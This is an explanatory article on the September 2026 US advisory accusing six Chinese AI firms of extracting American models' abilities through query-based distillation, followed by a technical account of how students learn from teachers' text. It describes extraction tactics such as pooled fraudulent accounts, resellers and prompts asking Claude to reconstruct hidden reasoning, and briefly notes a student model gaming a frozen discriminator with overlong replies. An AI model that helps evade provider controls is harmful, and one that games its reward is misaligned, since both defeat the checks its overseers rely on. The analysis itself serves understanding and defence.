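# Query-based distillation and the September 2026 US accusations against six Chinese AI firms

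## What the agencies alleged in September 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. A large, expensive model, called the teacher, answers many questions, and a smaller model, called the student, learns from the answers. The student is cheap to run and keeps much of the teacher's ability. The practice becomes contentious when the two models belong to different companies and the teacher's owner has forbidden it.

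On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of query-based distillation of American models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs signals intelligence; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks; and the FBI. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies made the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), numbered AA26-251A. They allege that since at least late 2024 the six firms have drawn "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from the Claude models of Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

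OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused China-based firms of large-scale distillation earlier in the year, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, made a similar charge on the government's behalf, and in June Anthropic singled out Alibaba. The September document added detail. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) points to its lists of which American systems each company used, and for what. Bloomberg also notes that the document came a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington to meet President Trump.

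### The vocabulary of the charge

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. An exchange is one prompt and the reply to it. Heavy traffic usually runs through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts to a provider's model and gets replies back. The customer gets nearly nothing but text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay on the provider's machines. Query-based distillation is distillation from prompts and replies alone. The agencies allege this kind of distillation, not theft of the models themselves.

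The meaning of "distillation" has changed over time, which causes some confusion. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* distinguishes an older technical sense, in which a student model learns to match all the probabilities a teacher model assigns to possible outputs, from the everyday sense, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's outputs. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, traces the older form to Google researchers in 2015 and says one common use today is to make synthetic training data, meaning training material that a model wrote. The agencies also use the phrase "synthetic training data" for what DeepSeek allegedly wanted.

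Such material can enter a model's training at several stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a collection that now runs to trillions of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, and this is the most natural place to use another model's replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it towards the ones that score well.

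Reasoning and agentic ability, both expensive to develop, come up repeatedly in the allegations. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer, and providers often hide or summarise it. Agentic ability is skill at carrying out many-step tasks with tools, such as editing and testing software. Several of the accused firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, so whatever those models learned from an American teacher model would be available to everyone.

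### Who is said to have taken what

The table contains only allegations and closely follows the agencies' wording. The Z.AI entry is based on Pogorelec's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose accounts match.

| Firm | Period alleged | American models named | Abilities said to be taken | Chinese model said to benefit |
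|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing with chain-of-thought drafts, agentic functions, question answering, creative and occupational writing, SFT | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Fable 5; GPT-oss-20b, GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, GPT-5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Image and Pro, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, SFT, RL | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o), Kimi K3 (from Claude Fable 5) |
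| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation, combining RL, SFT and distillation | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, RL, SFT | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5.2 | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
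| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | None named by Pogorelec or SecureWorld |

The agencies name Claude in all six rows, GPT in five, Gemini in three, and Grok only in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. They identify some models much more precisely than others. For StepFun they give exact version numbers, but for Alibaba they write "Claude Opus", a name that covers several models. Claude Code, in MiniMax's row, is a coding tool that runs on Claude models, not a separate model.

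The column of abilities also mixes things a model can do, such as mathematics, with ways of training one, such as SFT and RL. When the agencies write that Moonshot distilled "SFT optimization", they presumably mean that Moonshot used American models to produce or improve material for its own fine-tuning, but they don't say so. The ambiguity matters because taking worked solutions to maths problems from a competitor is very different from taking advice on how to arrange a training run.

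### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

The agencies combine four claims that need different evidence. They allege that the firms collected model outputs, that the firms trained on them, that this training is the core of how the firms build models, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

The best-supported allegation is that the firms collected outputs from American models. American providers are well placed to detect this because they hold the account records and traffic. According to SecureWorld's summary of the document's technical portion, it describes accounts with similar registration and payment details, and query volumes from thousands to millions on a single topic. StepFun allegedly spread its requests over pools of employee accounts, and MiniMax allegedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. These details seem to come from actual monitoring.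 The agencies also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that let customers in China reach services the American companies do not offer there.

The agencies do not publicly explain how they linked accounts to companies. They stress that resellers and aggregators strip out identifying information, and the more thoroughly this is done, the more the attribution must rest on other evidence, such as payment trails, intelligence sources or the content of the prompts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also cite company disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The companies that made those disclosures compete with the accused, and only they hold the logs. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the link for any row of the table.

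The agencies' general figure of "billions of tokens" is a total for six companies over almost two years, with no breakdown. That is a substantial amount of fine-tuning material, but it is in line with what researchers have assembled openly. RLHF Book lists OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Tülu 3, from 2024, has around a million prompts and 500 million tokens. "Billions" could therefore describe a single good public dataset or hundreds of them. The figures for individual companies help a little. Z.AI alone allegedly collected billions of tokens, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* mentions millions of exchanges for Moonshot.

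Training is harder to prove than collection because it happens inside the company building the student model. A provider can use its logs to establish that it sent out ten million answers, but not that those answers were used to train Kimi K3. Evidence of that could come from an inside source, a leaked dataset, an admission, or statistical traces in the finished model. The agencies assert the link without qualification ("to train its Kimi-K3 model") but present none of this evidence. Prompts can suggest the purpose of the collection. No ordinary business need would explain asking for the reasoning behind a million graded maths problems, so an analyst who saw that pattern could reasonably infer that the answers were meant for training.

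Not all the heavy use the agencies describe looks like distillation. They say MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code for internal software work. This may breach Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't imply that MiniMax trained a model on the output. The agencies also say that firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them "across teams of developers". These could have fed a distillation pipeline, or a few hundred programmers in Shanghai could have used them for everyday coding. The subscriptions probably served both purposes.

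The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They do give a reason for this claim, the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but only in a single sentence. The inference is weak, because a company may go to great lengths for a modest improvement to its product, particularly if the improvement is cheap. Supporting the claim would require knowing what the models could do without the American data, and the agencies offer no estimate. They do say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they put no number on that cost. SecureWorld calls the passage an "advocacy move", in which the agencies turn the company's own figure against it without any independent accounting.

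The agencies alleged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web cautions that awareness is not direction, and that the agencies call even awareness only likely. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the document and treats the phrase as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* made a stronger claim, reporting that the practice was "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by political leaders. The agencies' executive summary and their general statement on attribution mention only awareness, not encouragement.

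The agencies apply the phrase about official knowledge to the six firms' extraction in one place and to the whole sector's turn to "a comprehensive distillation strategy" in another. An official who reads the newspapers would know that Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, or at least that Americans say they do. By September 2026 the accusation had been public for months and the Chinese Commerce Ministry had already answered it. This general awareness is almost certain and proves very little. Awareness of the particular accounts and resellers would be much more serious, but the agencies do not distinguish it from general awareness.

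### Where the agencies draw the line

The agencies do not object to distillation itself, which they call "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". It would be hard for them to condemn it, because American companies rely on it so much. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in the later training stages of the year's leading models, and quotes Google's report on its Gemma 3 model as an example.

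The agencies describe the distillation as malicious because it is aggressive, targeted and on an industrial scale, extracts functions the provider has restricted, and depends on access that breaks the provider's terms of use. Only the last two features provide a rule to apply. "Industrial scale" has no threshold, and a large corporate customer or a testing organisation can also send millions of prompts. SecureWorld makes this point about detection, where a mistake harms an innocent customer.

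*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the companies' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, draws a simpler distinction between authorised and adversarial distillation. It acknowledges that the technique is dual-use, which makes it hard to discourage one kind without the other. On this view, what matters is whether the provider has given permission. Custom is a bit looser. Toner told the Senate that people largely regard academic distillation from the big companies' models as legitimate, so long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The same prompts and answers could therefore be considered legitimate for a professor but not for a rival firm.

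Whether the rival would also have broken the law is a separate question. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) examines copyright, trade secrets and contract as possible grounds, and holds that the legal stakes depend on how the copier gained access to the teacher model and which contractual or statutory limits applied. Fraudulent accounts would therefore matter a great deal. The wrong the agencies name most plainly is a breach of terms of use, which is primarily a private dispute between a seller and a customer. Treating it as a national security threat requires a further argument, and the agencies' argument is that the extraction threatens American technological leadership. CyberScoop notes that the American companies are themselves being sued by authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

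### The Chinese government's reply

Beijing took up the theme of double standards within a day. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told Bloomberg that the accusations were a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), shows that Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and open cooperation, and asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China". Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) reports that Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, a remark that does not appear in the ministry's transcript.

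The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest response the same day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the charges groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The spokesperson accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power, offered talks, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

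The ministry had used the same combination of arguments in July. After American accusations about Kimi K3, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled from American models and argued in the same statement that everybody distils, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes. The two positions are just about compatible, since the ministry can deny the conduct and also argue that it would be a trivial offence. In September the ministry again did not address the most important part of the charge, which is how the companies gained access to the models. Xinhua's report does not mention fraudulent accounts, resellers or regional restrictions. The counter-accusation does not address access either, because a company can download an open-weight Chinese model and train on its answers without getting past any controls.

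None of the six accused firms immediately responded to Bloomberg, and Moonshot AI declined to comment to AFP (*Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026).

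## How a model learns from another model's answers

In query-based distillation, a developer typically gathers prompts in an area where the student model is weak, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. Software discards the bad ones, such as maths solutions with a wrong final answer, programs that fail their tests, and refusals. The developer fine-tunes the student on the rest, tests it on new problems, and collects more of the teacher's replies where the student still fails. Most earlier work on copying reasoning between language models used the same steps of collecting, filtering and fine-tuning, according to *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

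The copying happens during fine-tuning. The student reads the prompt and, say, the first forty tokens of the teacher's reply, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher actually wrote more likely, and moves on to the next position. The adjustment is almost zero when the student already gave that token a high probability, and grows as that probability falls. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *SODA* (2026) that the student is trained to predict only the reply, not the prompt. The amounts of data and training can be modest. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained on them three times, in about 2,400 weight updates.

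### Full probabilities and plain text

The older form of distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, gives the student much more information than text does. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that the probabilities of the wrong answers reveal a lot about what a network has learned. An image classifier given a picture of a BMW will assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far larger than it assigns "carrot", and that ratio is useful to the student.

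In one test with handwritten digits, researchers removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

A chatbot's reply doesn't show these probabilities. The text looks the same whether the teacher gave a word a 99% probability or gave another word almost the same probability.

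Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed that a student model can learn from the teacher's text alone. They worked on machine translation and wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to do this directly, so they trained the student on the one translation that the teacher's search procedure ranked highest. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. They mention drawing random samples from the teacher only in a footnote, as an alternative. A chatbot's customers normally get random samples, which are useful for copying because training on many of them approximates training on the teacher's full probabilities.

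Write p(a) for the teacher's probability of token a, and q(a) for the student's. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher‖student) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Fine-tuning lowers a closely related quantity, the cross-entropy:

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + KL(teacher‖student)

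H(p) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is. Training the student cannot change H(p), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount, as Song and Zheng set out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026).

The copier cannot compute this sum, because it needs every p(a). But the copier sees a token that the teacher drew at random with those probabilities. If the training procedure scores the student by −log q of that token, the score will be too high on some draws and too low on others, but its average over many draws is the cross-entropy. Training on sampled text therefore has the same target as training on the full probabilities, as *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* both point out. This also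 holds for whole replies, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The equivalence assumes that the provider samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. If the provider sharpens them first, the student learns the sharpened version.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is

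0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.184 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each logit, and training moves each logit the opposite way. Hinton and colleagues derived a simple formula for it, the student's probability minus the teacher's. When the copier sees only a sampled token, the training procedure puts 1 in place of the teacher's probability for that token and 0 for the others.

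| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient from full probabilities | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient if the teacher writes A (70% of draws) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient if the teacher writes B (20%) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gradient if the teacher writes C (10%) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Average over draws | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

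When the teacher writes A, the update points in exactly the right direction but is twice as large as it should be. When the teacher writes C, the update raises the student's probability for C, which is already too high. The three updates, weighted by how often they occur, average to the full gradient. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) proves this for any sampling method that is right on average.

Because the copier can't see the probabilities, its gradient estimates are noisy. For token A, the gradient from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.46 around a true value of −0.3. The copier would need roughly 230 samples to reduce the error to a tenth of the true value, while someone who could see the probabilities could calculate that value directly. Real training needs far fewer samples at each position, because the same weights are used across millions of positions and much of the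 noise cancels out.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, compared learning from sampled labels with learning from the teacher's full probabilities. With S possible inputs, A possible labels and n samples, the student's error is of order √(SA/n) with sampled labels and S/n with full probabilities. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples with labels alone but only twice as many with probabilities, and with probabilities the error doesn't depend on the number of labels. For a language model, whose labels would be its entire vocabulary, the real gap is probably much smaller than the very large one these formulas imply. The theory treats every input as a separate case, whereas a language model applies what it learns from one prompt to many others.

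Plain text has some advantages over probabilities. Matching probabilities token by token requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way, which competing companies' models usually don't. With text, the student divides the reply into its own tokens. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues also found that students trained on a mixture of sampled tokens and full probabilities beat students trained on full probabilities alone. They attribute this to positions that allow only one right token, such as a plus sign in a derivation, where a sampled token pushes the student firmly towards it. Full probabilities work better where several words would do. An API customer can't make this mixture, and the researchers warn that with limited data and a small student, the two kinds of training can give different results even though the target is the same. Still, hiding the probabilities makes copying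 more expensive but does not prevent it.

### Four ways to use a teacher

Hiding the chain of thought probably hinders a copier more than hiding the probabilities does. The sampling argument applies only to text that the copier receives. If a teacher model reasons for 8,000 tokens and shows the customer 300, collecting more samples will not reveal the 8,000 reasoning tokens. The copier's choice of questions therefore matters as much as the number of answers it collects.

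Finished answers are the easiest to collect. They show the student what a good result looks like, such as which function to call or how long a summary should be. However, they mix the teacher's decisions with its way of writing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which covers models that operate web browsers, separates the choice of what to click from the phrasing around it. A small student has to learn both at once, and much of its training goes into the unfamiliar phrasing. Finished answers also leave out the reasoning behind them. A student that learns to produce only the 300 visible tokens may pick up the teacher's confident tone but little of its accuracy, a problem that Thinking Machines also mentions.

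The final answer to a maths problem may be a single token, but a solution with written-out reasoning gives the student perhaps a thousand tokens to learn from. It includes steps that the student can reuse on other problems, such as setting up an equation, testing a special case or going back after noticing a mistake. Since providers often hide the original chain of thought, a copier may ask the teacher to explain its work in the visible reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that some prompts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

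Such a reconstruction is not a record of what the teacher did. This may not matter much for training, because a correct derivation is useful wherever it came from. But a tidy reconstruction tends to leave out false starts and how the teacher recovered from them, and a student needs those examples to learn how to recover from its own mistakes when it works alone.

Reinforcement learning requires grades on the student's own work, which a teacher can also provide. A simple program can do the grading when the right answer is known, but not for a legal memo or an essay. A capable model can grade those using a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The scores show which of the student's attempts were worse and, if the rubric is good, why. The teacher's own answers can't provide this information. According to Chen and colleagues, a student that only imitates never learns what to avoid.

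*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rubric separates a better answer from a worse one more clearly than a single score does. A student model made two attempts at a number-theory problem. The first was partly right, and the second was fluent but made up. A grader that gave each attempt one overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. Grading on five separate criteria produced scores of 0.77 and 0.23.

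Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader of this kind. If so, Anthropic may have unusually good evidence, because a request to grade an answer has to include the answer. Anthropic's logs would then contain text from DeepSeek's own model, which would reveal much more about training than a list of maths questions would.

Finally, a teacher can invent tasks for the student. Anthropic says that the firms it accuses sought either good replies to train on directly or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for RL. A useful task comes with an automatic check. For example, the student might have to repair a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. The student can try hundreds of times and learn from the attempts that pass, with no more help from the teacher, whereas a model answer shows it only one solution. The student could even become better than the teacher at such tasks, since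 success depends on passing the tests rather than matching the teacher's answers. Anthropic publishes no examples of these tasks. If its account is right, the number of tokens taken is a poor guide to the ability gained, because a few hundred tokens of task description can support millions of tokens of practice.

### Why imitation drifts

Training on a teacher's answers or written-out reasoning has a weakness that researchers call exposure bias. The student learns to predict each next token from the teacher's correct text so far, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it drops a minus sign partway through a solution, its training has not shown it how to continue after that error, so it is more likely to make another.

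The damage can grow much faster than the length of the reply. Suppose a student makes an error once in every 10,000 tokens on average and, in the worst case, never recovers. In a 1,000-token reply, an average of about 48 tokens will come after an error. In a 2,000-token reply, the average is about 187, almost four times as many. Song and Zheng give the worst case as order εT², where ε is the error rate and T the length. Real models sometimes correct their errors, so these figures are upper limits.

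Wang, Yan and colleagues measured the effect in a student model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's text. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own text with those after the teacher's text. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer. This is a problem for anyone trying to copy reasoning and agentic ability, the skills that appear most often in the allegations, because they require long outputs in which each step depends on the ones before.

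### Teaching the student on its own work

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger and tested it on tasks including steering a car in a racing game. Watching an expert drive well does not teach a learner how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the learner drives, and the expert says what the learner should have done in the situations it reached.

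*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token given what the student has written so far. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, reinforcement learning to playing alone and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move.

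The same article shows a teacher grading a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin the wrong line of thought. It does not penalise the final answer, since that follows from everything before it. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

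This detail saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, who started with a student that had already learned from a teacher's text. RL raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Hugging Face lists several 2026 models trained with this method, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

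All of these developers could read their teachers' probabilities. Closed APIs normally don't show customers the probability that a model such as Claude would have written another model's text. Until recently, this prevented copiers from using on-policy distillation, but since late 2025 researchers have published several versions that need only the teacher's text.

Chi and colleagues train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. The student gets a reward when its reply looks like the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps learning as the student improves. The method works best if the student is first fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the teacher's replies, because otherwise the discriminator can tell the two apart too easily. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student soon learned to raise its score by writing extremely long replies.

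Chen and colleagues use a simpler method. They record the student's replies once, before any training, and then train the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. This method matched or beat the discriminator method in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained about ten times faster. Both methods use a fixed collection of teacher replies, so a copier could collect its material in one campaign and do all the later training where the provider can't see it.

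Hong and colleagues keep the teacher involved by having it grade the student's work. For each problem, the teacher reads four of its own solutions and eight attempts by the student, then writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria aimed at what the student is missing. It checks each of the student's attempts against every criterion, giving 32 to 96 verdicts per problem. A small Qwen student averaged 15.6% on four mathematics tests before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the average to 17.3%, on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities to 32.8%, and the text-only rubric method to 45.9%. The teacher scored 56.5%.

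Hong and colleagues attribute text's surprising advantage over probabilities to what the probabilities measure. They scored the same set of attempts with the rubric and with the teacher's probabilities. Correct attempts outscored wrong ones 90% of the time with the rubric but only 35% with the probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. The teacher seems to have assigned higher probabilities to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

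The comparison deserves some caution because it covers one small student and one subject. Fine-tuning on text also does far better with more material. Thinking Machines used 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, whereas Hong and colleagues had about 17,000 problems. Their other experiments, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, suggest that most of the gain comes from practising with any competent grader, with or without the rubric. A plain judge raised the student's score on the same competition by 38 points, and the rubric raised it by 41. The discriminator method of Chi and colleagues, which rewards resemblance to the teacher, raised it by only 3. Chi and colleagues had tested their method mainly on chat, where style matters more than in mathematics.

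On-policy methods also have a weakness, because the teacher must comment on text that it would never have written. Song and Zheng report that a teacher's accuracy in continuing a student's mathematical reasoning falls as the student's part gets longer. Wang, Yan and colleagues found that the teacher tends to mark down nearly everything after a bad start, which gives the student little idea what to do instead. To fix this, they go back to the last sound step, let the teacher continue from there, and train the student on its own mistake followed by the correction. This improved results by about 3%. The method uses the teacher's probabilities to locate the mistake, so an API customer could not use it in this form.

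### What has to be in place

The student must already be fairly capable. Agarwal and colleagues assume it can write adequate replies, since feedback on gibberish teaches it little. RL has a similar requirement, because a student that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from. Ordinary fine-tuning requires less of the student and can teach it things it would never have written, which is one reason this step usually comes first. Even so, a student that lacks the underlying mathematics will mostly learn what solutions look like.

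A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In research on pretraining that Song and Zheng discuss, a student of fixed size with a fixed amount of data improved as its teacher got stronger, then got worse as the teacher got stronger still. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation requires the two models to have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher to have abilities the student has not already learned, so high test scores alone are not enough. It is unclear how much these limits would affect the accused firms. The students in the text-only experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagship models have hundreds of billions or more and should be better able to learn from a strong teacher.

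The prompts must also cover the skill being copied. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on 7s and 8s, it misread 47.3% of all test digits, although adjusting two of its parameters cut this to 13.2%. That student could see the teacher's probabilities, which carried some information about the other eight digits. A copier that sees only text doesn't get this information, so it has to ask about everything it wants to copy. To learn to repair large programs, it needs prompts that cover many kinds of programs and faults and include the tool output a programmer would see while working.

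The replies must also be correct, because training teaches the student to imitate wrong replies as readily as right ones. In maths and code, software can check them. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of hard problems and the software discards the failures, the student learns from material that is better than the teacher's average work. In law or medicine there is no easy check, so the student learns the teacher's errors too. This may partly explain why software engineering and mathematics feature so often in the allegations, though their commercial value would also explain it.

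### Why a skill needs less data than knowledge

General knowledge is made up of a vast number of separate facts. Learning the boiling point of ethanol does not help a model name the mayor of Lyon, so each fact has to appear somewhere in its training data, usually more than once. A skill is more like a procedure. A model that learns to check its answer by substituting it back into the equation can do the same with every equation it is given. If the student model already learned the algebra in pretraining, the teacher's answers only have to show it when to use that algebra.

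Thinking Machines tested something close to this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a set of internal company documents. At first the model answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. Training on the documents alone raised the document score to 43% but cut the instruction-following score to 45%. Training on a mixture of documents and ordinary chat instead left instruction-following at 79% and the document score at 36%. Thinking Machines then used the original model as a teacher for on-policy distillation, on prompts that had nothing to do with the documents. Instruction-following recovered to 83%, and the document score rose slightly, to 41%. Distillation easily restored the lost behaviour, but the model had needed the documents themselves to learn the facts, and it still got most of the questions about them wrong.

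In another experiment, the same team trained a model on mathematics with RL, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had needed 70. When they repeated the distillation with a single calculus problem and 5,120 attempts at it, the student still came close to its teacher's score on the AIME. The experiment shows that a student may need very little information from its teacher, but it is an extreme case, because the teacher was the same model with some extra training and the student already had nearly everything it needed. A Chinese model learning from Claude starts much further from its teacher.

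A copier can skip most of the work of RL because RL provides so little information. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit, so a million scored attempts contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A developer may spend a fortune on computing to find that information, since most attempts fail, but a copier needs only the strategy that worked. Pretraining offers no such shortcut because the knowledge is so extensive, and Thinking Machines describes it as very difficult to distil.

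The agencies' figure of billions of tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Even if one firm had taken all of the material, it could not have built a model's general knowledge from it, and it would have had little reason to try when other text was far cheaper. But a few billion well-chosen tokens would be plenty for teaching a capable model to reason through problems or repair software.

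## What published experiments show about copying from answers

In 2023 researchers at Berkeley concluded that copying ChatGPT from its answers was a "false promise". In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that much smaller models had learned most of its R1 model's mathematical skill by training on text R1 had written. Both results appear sound. The two teams copied different things into very different student models, which explains most of the difference between their results.

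### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant built at Stanford for less than $600. The team started from Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more instructions from 175 human-written examples and to answer them, which produced 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

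This was a small test, and the judges had built one of the two models. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. They restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms already prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

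Several other groups built similar copies that spring, and one of them rated its model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers, all of which users had already posted online. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on amounts of imitation data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

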